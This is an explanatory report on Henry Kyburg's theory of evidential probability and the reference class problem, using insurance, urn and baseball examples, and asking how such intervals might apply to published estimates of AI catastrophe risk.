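# Kyburg's evidential probability and the choice of reference classes for AI risk

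## Probabilities for single events and the reference class problem

Evidential probability is a theory of how to derive a probability for a single event from known frequencies. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg (1928–2007) developed it in a series of works between 1961 and 2001. Each probability in this theory is an interval, such as 0.02 to 0.15. A set of rules selects a class of similar cases from the competing classes, and the interval comes from the record of that class. The theory covers all uncertain events, but it is most interesting for those that have never happened, because it is hardest to see what a figure like "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could be based on.

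Such numbers are now common. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (McGreevy 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) lists other estimates: 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, offered 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". In another interview, quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026), Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", then added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

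Agreement on a figure would not supply the missing basis. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models agreed more closely than the researchers, but 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they mostly echo what people have already written. If so, their figures still depend on human estimates.

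Harford describes a more promising idea, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters give probabilities for harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford suggests that the smaller harms, which people can observe, may be evidence about the larger ones. Perhaps they are, but we still need a reason to treat accidents that kill a thousand people as the right reference class for AI killing a billion.

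### From a frequency to a single case

Life insurers face a milder version of the same difficulty. When a man of thirty applies for a policy, the insurer needs a probability that he will die this year, and has to estimate it from deaths among other people. Professional Adviser's *Smokers face 1 in 100 chance of dying at 60* gives figures from British tables for insured lives. At thirty, a male smoker has 8 chances in 10,000 of dying, while a male non-smoker and a female smoker each have 4 in 10,000.

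A *frequency* is the share of a group that has some feature, here 8 deaths for every 10,000 male smokers aged thirty. The *reference class* is the group whose record the insurer consults, and the *target property* is the feature it counts, death within the year. *Direct inference* is the step from the frequency in the class to a probability for this one applicant. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, the philosopher Paul Thorn gives a simple example. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint, the dog next door, has fleas is 0.05. Weather forecasters and doctors reason the same way, usually without using the term.

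The choice of target property matters for AI. Scribner points out that "doom" means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years. The question Kauk used has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment. Two people who both answer "10%" may be giving probabilities for different events.

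The choice of reference class causes more trouble. Suppose the insurer's applicant smokes. He belongs both to the class of thirty-year-old male smokers, whose rate is 8 in 10,000, and to the class of all thirty-year-old men. If a quarter of insured men that age smoke (an invented share) and the rate for non-smokers is 4 in 10,000, the rate in the wider class is 5 in 10,000. Both rates are correct, but they give the same man different probabilities. He may also ride a motorcycle, live in Leeds and have two grandparents over ninety, and each of these facts puts him in more classes with their own rates. The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which class to use.

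An insurer can tolerate some arbitrariness here because it sells thousands of policies and needs its predictions to be accurate overall. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for one individual. An AI catastrophe that ended humanity would be a single case, without thousands of others over which the errors could average out.

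### Reichenbach's rule and where it runs out

The classic answer comes from the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953). He held that a probability describes how often one kind of event occurs in a long sequence of events, so strictly speaking a single event has no probability. Because people still have to make decisions about events such as tomorrow's storm, he allowed single events a substitute called a weight, taken from a suitable reference class, as Kyburg and Teng (2001) explain in *Evidential Probability*. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

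Reichenbach's rule works well for the smoker. The tables cover both men of thirty and the narrower class of male smokers of thirty, so the insurer uses the smokers' rate of 8 in 10,000. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) applies the rule to a baseball game that the New York Mets are about to play at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. There are statistics for home games and for home games that Gooden pitched, but none that mention Hernandez, so the rule selects the home games that Gooden pitched, and Hernandez's presence makes no difference.

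The rule depends on the word "reliable". Without it, the narrowest class would always be the one that contains only the case itself, whether that is an applicant or a game. The frequency in that class is either 0 or 1, and anyone who knew which would not need a probability. Narrowing a class makes its members more like the case but leaves fewer observations, so even classes with many members can lack reliable statistics. For example, people born in the same year as a man of thirty resemble him closely in one respect, but most of them are still alive. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) note in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that it is usually not feasible to build a complete life table for such a group from observed deaths alone.

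The rule also assumes that one of the classes is narrower than the other, and often neither is. Reichenbach himself noted that there may be good statistics for a class A and for a class C, but too few for their overlap. He wrote that "the calculus of probability cannot help in such a case", because the rates in A and in C do not determine the rate in the overlap.

Counts from two invented towns prove this. In each town, 100 people smoke (class A), 100 ride motorcycles (class C), and 10 do both. The target property B is death during the term of a twenty-year policy.

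| Group | Members in each town | Deaths in the first town | Deaths in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who do not ride | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Riders who do not smoke | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Smokers who ride (A-and-C) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All smokers (A) | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All riders (C) | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Both towns have a death rate of 10% among smokers and 20% among riders, and the classes and their overlap are the same size in each. Yet no smoking rider dies in the first town, while all of them die in the second. More generally, if *k* of the ten smoking riders die, where *k* is any whole number from 0 to 10, along with 10 − *k* of the other smokers and 20 − *k* of the other riders, then total deaths remain 10 among smokers and 20 among riders, but the death rate in the overlap is *k*/10.

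Most people will feel sure that smoking riders die more often than either group as a whole. They are probably right, but they are relying on what they know about smoking and riding, not on the two rates. With an overlap of ten people, the counts impose no bound on the death rate for smoking riders. A larger overlap would help a little. If 50 of the 100 smokers also rode, that rate could not exceed 20%, because only 10 smokers died. Loui points out that anyone who knows how far the two classes overlap can calculate such bounds, though this takes some computation.

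In such cases, Reichenbach recommended gathering more data and making no judgment until it came in. An insurer can follow that advice because it will encounter more riders who smoke. The advice is much less useful for AI, because after a first catastrophe there might be no later cases to learn from. People also dispute whether AI catastrophe belongs to any reference class at all.

Others think Reichenbach gave up too early. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible even when nobody knows the rate in the overlap. Thorn's example again uses Flint, now known to be a dachshund. Sixty percent of small-breed dogs live at least twelve years, forty percent of boarhounds do, a dachshund is a small-breed boarhound, and there are no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach would decline to give a probability that Flint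 reaches twelve. Thorn finds it reasonable to say that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and cites Kyburg and Teng in support. By the reasoning in the table, the true share of dachshunds that reach twelve could lie well outside that range, so the interval cannot be a bound on the share. It has to be a claim about what the two known rates justify someone in expecting, and they may not justify that much.

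### Kyburg's proposal

Kyburg was born in New York City, studied at Yale and Columbia, and joined the philosophy department at Rochester in 1965. According to the University of Rochester's obituary, he chaired the department for thirteen years from 1969 and also became a professor of computer science in 1986. The computer science post fits his work, because a program that reasons from incomplete statistics needs an explicit procedure for choosing among them. Loui, also at Rochester, wrote the first program to carry out Kyburg's procedure.

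Kyburg first presented the theory in his 1961 book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. He kept Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes but expressed frequencies as intervals. A well-studied class might have a rate between 0.30 and 0.32, while a class about which nothing is known has a rate between 0 and 1. The class that contains only the case itself has the interval 0 to 1, and under Kyburg's rules such an uninformative interval cannot displace an informative one. He also distinguished statements about frequencies in a class from statements about the probability of a single case. "Between 30% and 32% of home games are wins" is about a class of games, while "the probability of winning tonight is between 0.30 and 0.32" is about one game, given what somebody knows. Loui regards this separation as the system's achievement, because conflicts between frequencies can then be settled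 before any probability is stated.

*The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974) contains the full formal system. In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) acknowledged that the system had some technical difficulties and that, in working through examples, it was hard to be sure "when you had got hold of the right reference class". This was a serious admission for a theory mainly concerned with choosing reference classes, and the 1983 paper rebuilt the framework for making the choice. The latest of the four versions is in *Uncertain Inference* (2001), a textbook that he wrote with the computer scientist Choh Man Teng. Its chapter on evidential probability reduces the idea to two requirements, that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything known about that event. These are hard to satisfy together,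 because everything known about an event usually describes a class with one member, while useful frequencies come from classes with many.

Strict frequentists assigned probabilities only to long runs of events, while personalists assigned them to any event, based on each person's opinion. Kyburg agreed with the personalists that single events have probabilities, but like the frequentists he based the numbers on frequencies, so two people with the same evidence should arrive at the same interval.

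Kyburg (1983), in *Rational Belief*, objected to the personalists that if probability is just degree of belief, the only demand on a person's beliefs is that they obey the probability calculus, which roughly means never accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose. Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate for AI meets that demand, and so does a sceptic's 0.01%, as long as each person's other probabilities are consistent with it. Deferring to experts does not solve the problem, because people disagree about who the experts are. Kyburg wanted a theory of rational belief to provide "a standard for sorting expert sheep from ...".

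The next sections cover how Kyburg gets intervals from counts, his rules for choosing among competing reference classes, and critics' objections to those rules. The report then applies the rules to the classes that people cite in arguments about AI: dangerous technologies, failed predictions of doom, and species displaced by more capable newcomers. Nobody appears to have published such an application, so the intervals for AI are new calculations unless the text names a source.

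## How Kyburg gets a probability interval from frequencies

Kyburg starts from statements about frequencies, written %x(T(x), R(x), p, q), which mean that the proportion of Rs that are Ts is between p and q. R is the reference class and T is the target property. In *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, for example, he writes "%x(x lands heads, x is tossed, 0.48, 0.52)" for the claim that between 48% and 52% of tosses land heads. Kyburg assumes that the world contains finitely many objects, so the target property has exactly one true rate in any class with members. The statement gives an interval because people seldom know that rate exactly.

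The members of a class can also be pairs, triples or longer sequences of objects. A sample of ten tosses can therefore count as one member of the class of all samples of ten tosses. Kyburg later uses this to infer rates from samples.

### From a class to one of its members

A probability always belongs to a sentence relative to a *body of knowledge*, the set of statements that somebody accepts as evidence. Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, explain the conditions with a draw from an urn. Suppose Ann has drawn a ball, and let S be the sentence "Ann's ball is white". The interval [0.7, 0.8] is a candidate for the probability of S if Ann's body of knowledge contains three statements:

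- Between 70% and 80% of the balls in the urn are white.
- Ann's ball is one of the balls in the urn.
- S is true if and only if Ann's ball is white.

If Ann knew that exactly 15 of the 20 balls were white, the interval would shrink to the single point [0.75, 0.75]. The result is only a candidate because the ball may belong to other classes with different rates, and Kyburg has separate rules for choosing among them.

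Kyburg justifies the step from the urn to the single ball by counting possibilities. Suppose the urn holds four balls and Ann knows that exactly three are white. Her evidence leaves four possibilities, one for each ball that could be the non-white one. Her ball is white in three of them, so S is true in three quarters of the possibilities. Kyburg (2013) states the general theorem in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s that went online after his death. If the evidence consists only of "between p and q of the Rs are Ts" and "a is an R", then the proportion of possible worlds fitting the evidence in which "a is a T" is true lies between p and q.

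Real people never have so little evidence. Ann also knows who drew the ball, when and with which hand. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, complains that defenders of direct inference tend to prove it for someone who knows one statistic, then apply it to people who know a great deal, adding only that nothing else they know should be relevant. Deciding what is relevant is the hard part. Kyburg disregards facts that come with no useful statistics, so he treats a toss that Jane makes on Tuesday as just a toss. He would rather use too little knowledge than assume something about Jane's Tuesday tosses that nobody knows.

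### Sentences that are true or false together

In Ann's case the third statement is trivial, but in other cases it matters. Suppose Sam will toss a coin and take the train only if it lands heads. "Sam takes the train" is then true exactly when "the toss lands heads" is. Under Kyburg's *equivalence principle*, two sentences have the same probability if the body of knowledge implies that they are both true or both false. So the probability that Sam takes the train is [0.48, 0.52], which comes from a class of coin tosses, not from a class of journeys. *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (Kyburg 2013), a 1980s paper that also went online after his death, gives a case like this as an example of a reference class that is only "accidentally" related to the sentence.

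The proof is that in every possible world that fits the evidence, either both sentences are true or neither is, so they are true in the same share of those worlds. It is enough that Sam's promise is in the body of knowledge; the link between the two sentences doesn't have to be a matter of logic.

This allows evidence to come from unexpected places, but it also excludes a lot. Harford suggested that smaller AI accidents may be evidence about larger ones. The rate of accidents that kill at least a thousand people is not a candidate for the probability of extinction, because nobody knows that one happens if and only if the other does. A one-way implication can still limit the probability of extinction. Peden (2017), in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, lists Kyburg's axioms, one of which is that a sentence cannot be less probable than another sentence that implies it. AI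 cannot kill everyone without killing at least a thousand people, so if the probability of an AI accident on that scale were [0.1, 0.3], the upper limit for extinction could be no higher than 0.3. The lower limit could still be zero.

### Classes that Kyburg bars

Some reference classes give absurd results even when the frequencies are correct. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. The class made up of those 500 heads and the next toss has 501 members, at least 500 of which land heads, so its rate of heads is either 500/501 or 1. The next toss certainly belongs to this class, so [0.998, 1] is a candidate for the probability that it lands heads. The class made up of the 500 tails and the next toss gives [0, 0.002] for the same event.

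According to Thorn, Kyburg noticed this problem in 1961. Thorn builds a similar class for Flint the dachshund. If 30 of 100 dachshunds die before the age of twelve, the proportion of long-lived dogs in the class of those 30 plus Flint is either 0 or 1/31. This class is also narrower than the class of dachshunds, so Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes would favour it.

The same trick works with target properties. The best-known example is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald on record is also grue, so the record seems to support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

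Call a coin toss "headish" if it takes place before noon today and lands heads, or after noon and lands tails. Suppose all 1,000 tosses on record took place before noon, and 900 landed heads. Then 90% of the recorded tosses are heads and 90% are headish. A toss this afternoon is headish if and only if it lands tails, so the record seems to make heads about 90% likely under one description and tails about 90% likely under the other.

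Kyburg's answer is to restrict which predicates may serve as target properties and which may define reference classes. Under the restriction that Kyburg and Teng adopted in 2001, as Peden describes it, terms on the list of reference classes may be combined with "and" but not with "or". For example, "chemical element" and "laboratory sample" may both be on the list without "chemical element or laboratory sample" being on it. The class of past heads plus the next toss is an "or" class, and so is the class of short-lived dachshunds plus Flint. A separate list of target properties can leave out "headish".

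This works, but the list comes from outside the theory. Someone's language could have a simple word for headish and none for heads. That person would have to define heads as "headish and before noon, or not headish and after noon," so a ban on "or" would remove the ordinary property and keep the strange one. Which classes are admissible therefore depends on the language that somebody chose before any calculation began. Kyburg made much the same point about rivals such as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who derived probabilities from the structure of a formal language. He wrote that personal judgment enters through the choice of language in any theory that gives probabilities to sentences. His own theory also gives probabilities to sentences, so two people with the same evidence get the same interval only if they also agree on which terms count.

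Thorn tries to improve on a list. To work out the rate for Flint plus the short-lived dachshunds, a person has to consider two cases, one in which Flint lives to twelve and one in which he does not, and so treat him separately from the other members. But direct inference assumes that Flint is no different from the others in any way that matters. Thorn therefore excludes a statistic if a person can justify it only by singling out the individual in question. This test explains what is wrong with the class, whereas the ban on "or" only removes it. However, the test depends on every chain of reasoning that could justify a statistic, and Thorn concedes that it may sometimes be impossible in practice to tell whether a statistic fails.

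### From a sample to an accepted rate

People usually estimate a rate from a sample instead of counting the whole class, so Kyburg needs a way to get from the sample to a statement like "between 47% and 53% of tosses land heads". He does this by *acceptance*. Once the lower end of a statement's probability interval reaches a chosen *acceptance level*, such as 0.95, people add the statement to their body of knowledge and reason from it as if it were true. How high the level should be depends on what is at stake.

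Kyburg thought scientists already did this. When he needed the mass of a proton, he looked it up in a handbook and treated the mass as certain to lie inside the interval given there, though he would not have been shocked to find a different value in the next edition.

Unlike ordinary premises, accepted statements cannot always be combined. If a hundred independent statements each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. Kyburg therefore lets a person accept each of the hundred without accepting that all of them are true. He also suggests a higher acceptance threshold for evidence than for the conclusions drawn from it. The evidence threshold would be the square root of the practical one, about 0.975 for a practical threshold of 0.95, so that any two pieces of evidence can safely be combined. Haenni and colleagues report considerable controversy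 over whether a fully probabilistic account should replace acceptance.

The next step is to show that a sample can make a statement about a rate 0.95 probable, without assuming anything about the rate in advance. In Kyburg's example, a quantity follows a bell curve around an unknown average, with a known standard deviation of 1. Of all measurements of such a quantity, 68% fall within 1 of the average. Suppose one measurement is 10. "This measurement is within 1 of the average" is then true if and only if the average lies between 9 and 11. By the equivalence principle, the probability that the average lies between 9 and 11 is 0.68.

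Bayesian statisticians object that this reasoning relies on a hidden *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible averages before the measurement. They point out that a prior spread evenly over all possible values leads to the same answer. Kyburg replies that getting the same answer doesn't show that he used the prior, and that his argument doesn't need one. He seems right about that, but the argument does require that the measurer have no other useful evidence about the average. Someone who already knew that the average was below 9.5 could not still assign a probability of 0.68 to the range from 9 to 11 based on this one measurement.

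Counts work the same way. Whatever the true rate of heads, roughly 95% or more of all samples of 1,000 tosses have a share of heads within 3.1 percentage points of it. If 500 of the 1,000 tosses landed heads, this sample is within 3.1 points of the true rate if and only if the rate lies between 46.9% and 53.1%. Someone whose acceptance level is 0.95 can accept that the rate lies in that range, and [0.469, 0.531] becomes a candidate interval for the probability that the next toss lands heads.

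Further evidence can also reverse acceptance. Kyburg imagines testing the hypothesis that 20% of the draws from an urn are black. An early sample with 22% black supports it. If the share in the whole sample later reaches 30%, the hypothesis loses its support, although the early draws are still part of the evidence.

### The interval when nothing has happened yet

A *zero-event class* is one in which nobody has ever observed the target property. The calculation for such classes fits ordinary statistics into Kyburg's framework. The figures below are new calculations, not Kyburg's.

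Let r be the unknown rate in the class and n the number of cases in the sample. If the cases are a random sample, the chance that none of them has the target property is (1 − r)ⁿ. Let a be 1 minus the acceptance level, so a is 0.05 when the level is 0.95. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to a and solving for r gives the bound:

b = 1 − a^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than b, fewer than a share a of all samples of size n would contain no events.

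We can turn this into a direct inference by considering a statistician who follows a fixed policy. When a sample contains no events, she reports that the rate is at most b. Otherwise, she reports that the rate is at most 1, which is always true. The first report is false only if the rate is above b, and in that case fewer than 5% of samples contain no events. So at least 95% of her reports are true, whatever the rate. Today's sample contained no events, so today's report is true if and only if the rate is at most b. The statement that the rate is at most b therefore reaches the 0.95 level, and the interval for the class is [0, b].

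| Cases without an event | Upper limit at the 0.95 level | Upper limit at the 0.99 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 91 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

For n = 10 at the 0.95 level, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259. For large samples, the limit is about 3/n at the 0.95 level and 4.6/n at 0.99. A stricter acceptance level gives a wider interval. At a level of 1, the upper limit would be 1 however long the record, because no finite run without an event can prove that the rate is low.

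Kyburg's use of the 95% figure can be challenged. The statistician's reports are true at least 95% of the time across all samples, but she gives the same report for every sample from this class that contains no events. Within that narrower group, her report is either always true or always false, and nobody knows which, so the interval is [0, 1]. Kyburg can still use the 95% figure only because, under his rules, an interval of [0, 1], whichever class it comes from, cannot displace an informative one.

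The bound also depends on random sampling. The formula raises the chance of "no event" to the nth power, which is valid only if the cases are independent draws from the class. Ten reactors built to the same flawless design are closer to one case than to ten, and with one case the upper limit is 0.95. The new case must also be, as far as anyone knows, no more dangerous than a random member of the class. Both assumptions are strong for historical records. Nobody drew past inventions at random, and people can only look back on the ones that humanity survived.

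Kyburg bars the reference class "the past cases or the new one" for the same reason he bars the class of past heads plus the next toss. Using this class would avoid the sampling assumption and give much narrower intervals than those in the table. If none of ten past cases had the target property, the rate among those ten plus the new one is either 0 or 1/11, which gives [0, 0.09]. With 91 past cases, the interval would be [0, 0.011].

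Once Kyburg accepts the bound, he also leaves out the small risk that it is wrong, and for rare events that risk can be larger than the bound itself. At the 0.95 level, up to 5% of the probability may belong to rates above b, which in the worst case are close to 1. Including that 5% would raise the upper limit from 0.26 to about 0.30 with ten cases (0.95 × 0.26 + 0.05), and from 0.03 to about 0.08 with 91 cases. Haenni and colleagues sketch a second-order version of the theory that keeps track of the risk that the accepted evidence is false. They have to assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they expect that Kyburg would have objected strongly.

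### What the interval means

The tosses have one true rate of heads, and [0.47, 0.53] is an estimate of it. The probability that the next toss lands heads is different, because it depends on what somebody knows. If that knowledge gives only an interval, then the interval is the probability, not a range of guesses about a true probability somewhere inside it.

Ann's four balls show why Kyburg doesn't pick a point inside the interval. Suppose she now knows only that two or three of them are white, so the probability that her ball is white is [0.5, 0.75]. There are ten ways to colour four balls with two or three white, and her ball is white in six of them. If she counts each colouring equally, the answer is 0.6. If she instead gives equal weight to "two are white" and "three are white", it is 0.625. Carnap tried both weightings, and Kyburg thought that Carnap and his followers never found more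 than an intuitive justification for their choices. Ann's evidence gives no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.625, so anyone who reports either number has added something to the evidence. Haenni and colleagues conclude that nobody can defend any particular degree of belief inside the interval.

Kyburg connects intervals to action. If a ticket pays one dollar when S is true, a person for whom the probability of S is [p, q] should not sell it for less than 100p cents or buy it for more than 100q cents. If the interval is [0.48, 0.52], it is a mistake to sell at 40 cents or buy at 60. Between 48 and 52 cents, the interval rules out neither buying nor selling.

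Intervals also combine differently from single numbers. Kyburg imagines someone who knows that a die favours either the one over the two or the two over the one, but doesn't know which. In figures made up for illustration, the probability of a one might be [0.10, 0.23] and that of a two the same. The probability of "one or two" is still close to 1/3, because whatever one of these faces gains, the other loses. Adding the endpoints would ignore this and give [0.20, 0.46].

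Two people can correctly assign different intervals to the same event because the probability is relative to a body of knowledge. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, gives the example of a fish that may be a goldfish. The probability that it is a goldfish is 0.015 for someone who knows only that it is a fish and that 1.5% of fish are goldfish. It is 0.45 for someone who knows only that the fish comes from Tank 7, where 45% of the fish are goldfish. Peden treats both figures as objective relations between statements, not as reports of anyone's confidence. Either person could be mistaken about what follows from the evidence, and more evidence would change the probability.

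The least informative interval is [0, 1], the *vacuous interval*. Peden's example is whether Borneo will have more rain than the Amazon in the year 250,000. No statistics bear on the question, but the class that contains only that year always supplies [0, 1], and this is the probability when no other class supplies a narrower interval. It differs from a probability of 50%, because someone who thinks the chance is 50% should refuse to pay 60 cents for the dollar ticket, while [0, 1] does not rule out any price between nothing and a dollar. By Kyburg's rule for negations, if the probability of S is [p, q], the probability that S is false is [1 − q, 1 − p]. So a person with no relevant statistics about AI gets [0, 1] both for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and for the claim that it will not.

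## Kyburg's rules for choosing among reference classes

Most events belong to several classes with useful statistics, and each class supplies its own candidate interval. Kyburg narrows the candidates to a single probability using three rules (richness, specificity and strength), each of which gives a reason to ignore some of them. If conflicting candidates remain, he replaces them with one interval wide enough to contain them. He revised this procedure more than once, and his versions sometimes give different answers.

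### Nesting and conflict

Two intervals *nest* if one lies inside the other, and *conflict* otherwise. The intervals [0.3, 0.5] and [0, 1] nest, while [0.4, 0.8] and [0.3, 0.7] conflict even though they overlap from 0.4 to 0.7.

Kyburg treats two intervals as agreeing if one contains the other and as disagreeing if neither does, even when they overlap. Suppose, to use Loui's baseball figures, that the Mets win between 40% and 80% of their home games and between 30% and 70% of the games in which Hernandez bats. For a home game with Hernandez, Kyburg does not intersect the intervals to get [0.4, 0.7]. Intersecting would make sense if both intervals were estimates of the same rate, but they are estimates of two different rates. The Mets might win 78% of home games and 32% of Hernandez games, and then the intersection would contain neither figure.

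Under this definition of conflict, the vacuous interval [0, 1] cannot displace an informative one, because it contains every other interval and so never conflicts with any of them.

### Richness

A *joint distribution* records how often each combination of features occurs, such as each urn together with each colour of ball. A *marginal distribution* covers only one of those features. The richness rule, as Haenni and colleagues state it, is to ignore a statistic from a marginal distribution when it conflicts with one from the full joint distribution.

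Kyburg (2013), in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a paper from the late 1980s that went online after his death, gives an example that shows how this works. A room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine small urns hold four black balls and one white ball each. A tenth urn holds the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. Someone picks an urn at random, then picks a ball at random from that urn. The shares of all such draws are:

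| Urn | Black ball | White ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine small urns | 0.720 | 0.180 | 0.900 |
| The tenth urn | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.745 | 0.255 | 1.000 |

The probability that the ball is black is 0.9 × 4/5 + 0.1 × 14/55 = 0.745. The richness rule removes the 0.50 obtained by counting all the balls in the room, because that count ignores the urns and the procedure does not give every ball the same chance. A ball in a small urn has a 1/50 chance of being drawn, while a ball in the tenth urn has a 1/550 chance.

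A Bayesian would also answer 0.745, using 0.9 and 0.1 as the prior probabilities of the two kinds of urn. The two approaches still agree if the person sees that the ball is black. The chance that it came from the tenth urn is then 0.025/0.745, or about 0.034. The share of all draws that come from the tenth urn is 0.1, which conflicts with 0.034, but the richness rule removes the 0.1 because it ignores colour. Kyburg accepts Bayes' theorem when the prior is a known frequency.

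This case needs its own rule because the draws are not a subset of the balls. Each draw is a pair, an urn and a ball from it, so the class of draws is not narrower than the class of balls. Kyburg also says that no subset of the hundred balls could have a rate of 0.745. This is a mistake, since 0.745 is 41/55, the rate in a subset of 41 black balls and 14 white ones. The mistake does not affect his argument, because nobody would have a reason to use those 55 balls as the reference class.

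Kyburg gives a similar example from biology. In almost every species of mammal, the females that reproduce bear live young. But it would be a mistake to expect an arbitrary mammal to bear live young, because about half of all mammals are male. The rate among species can be far from the rate among individual animals, just as the rate among urns can be far from the rate among balls.

### Specificity

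The specificity rule applies when two conflicting statistics remain after the richness rule is applied and one reference class is known to be a subset of the other. The rule is to ignore the statistic for the broader class.

An imaginary fifty-year-old American, Mrs Jones, wants to know her chance of living another two years. Suppose that between 94.5% and 96.5% of American women of fifty do so, which gives the interval [0.945, 0.965], and that the interval for those with Polish ancestors is [0.920, 0.950]. The two intervals overlap, but they conflict because neither lies inside the other. If Mrs Jones has Polish ancestors, the national interval drops out because the Polish-American group is a subset of the national one, and her probability is [0.920, 0.950].

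This looks like Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But Kyburg only asks whether the Polish figures conflict with the national ones, so nobody has to decide whether the Polish figures are reliable enough. A class with very few observations gets a wide interval, which will probably contain the national one. If it does, there is no conflict and specificity does not apply.

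Kyburg had to extend the rule to cover classes that contain different kinds of thing. Suppose half the balls in a room are black, and ball 18 is in an urn in the room in which 80% are black. The probability that ball 18 is black is 0.8, because the balls in the urn are a subset of the balls in the room. Now suppose someone is about to choose a ball from the room, and half of such choosings yield a black ball. If the ball will come from the same urn, 0.8 is again the right figure, but the balls in the urn are not a subset of the choosings, which are events. Kyburg therefore lets the urn's figure replace the 0.5 if people also know that 80% of choosings *from that urn* yield a black ball, since those choosings are a subset of all choosings from the room. He requires this extra knowledge because the rate among choosings from the urn might not match the rate among the balls in it.

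Kyburg's student Bülent Murtezaoğlu wrote a program that applies rules of this kind. *An Evidential Probability Shell User's Manual for version 1.00* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 1990) demonstrates it on invented counts in which 90,000 of 100,000 birds can fly but only one of 1,000 penguins can. The data also include the fact that penguins are birds. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program returns [0.898, 0.902] for the probability that Tweety flies. Once the user adds that Tweety is a penguin, it returns [0.0002, 0.0055].

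### Strength

After the richness and specificity rules have been applied, the strength rule ignores any remaining interval that contains a narrower one. Suppose Mrs Jones lives in Rochester, where the interval for women of fifty is [0.930, 0.975], and nobody knows anything about her ancestors. The Rochester interval contains the national one, [0.945, 0.965], so the rule ignores it and her probability is the national interval. This is sensible if the Rochester interval is wider only because fewer women of fifty live there, since the extra width is then no evidence that women in Rochester die at a different rate.

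Haenni and colleagues call the strength rule controversial, and most of the criticism of Kyburg's rules concerns it. The intervals for classes with no events all start at zero, so for any two of them, one lies inside the other, and the strength rule selects the one with the longer record. If ten cases without an event give [0, 0.26] and 91 give [0, 0.03], the rule selects [0, 0.03].

The order of the rules can change the result. Suppose Mrs Jones lives in Rochester and has Polish ancestors. Specificity comes before strength, and it removes the national figure, which conflicts with the Polish one. The strength rule can then no longer use the narrower national interval to remove Rochester's. Rochester's [0.930, 0.975] and the Polish [0.920, 0.950] conflict, and neither class is a subset of the other, so the result is the smallest interval that contains both, [0.920, 0.975]. If strength came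 first, the national figure would remove Rochester's and the result would be [0.920, 0.950]. Kyburg's paper from the late 1980s contains a condition that seems to be meant for such cases. A wide interval is irrelevant next to a narrower one only if no third statistic has made the narrower one irrelevant.

The acceptance level matters as well, because it sets the width of every interval that comes from a sample. Take an invented class in which 5,000 of 10,000 members have the target property, and a subclass in which 60 of 100 do. The usual approximation gives these intervals:

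| Acceptance level | Whole class | Subclass | Relation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | [0.490, 0.510] | [0.504, 0.696] | conflict | [0.504, 0.696] |
| 0.99 | [0.487, 0.513] | [0.474, 0.726] | nest | [0.487, 0.513] |

At the lower level the subclass conflicts with the whole class, so specificity selects the subclass. At the higher level the subclass interval is wide enough to contain the whole-class interval, so strength selects the whole class. Requiring stronger evidence therefore produces a much narrower interval, which most people would not expect. This cannot happen when the rates are far apart. In the 1990 manual's Tweety example, the program selects the penguins at all three levels tested, 0.51, 0.95 and 0.99.

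### When no rule separates the candidates

The Nixon diamond is a puzzle about whether someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican is a pacifist. Suppose 90% of Quakers are pacifists and 20% of Republicans are. The two rates conflict, neither group is a subset of the other, and there are no figures for Republican Quakers. In the late 1980s Kyburg thought it "not entirely unreasonable" that conflicting information could leave a person in ignorance. He added that people can sometimes do better, but doubted that any completely general procedure for doing so was credible.

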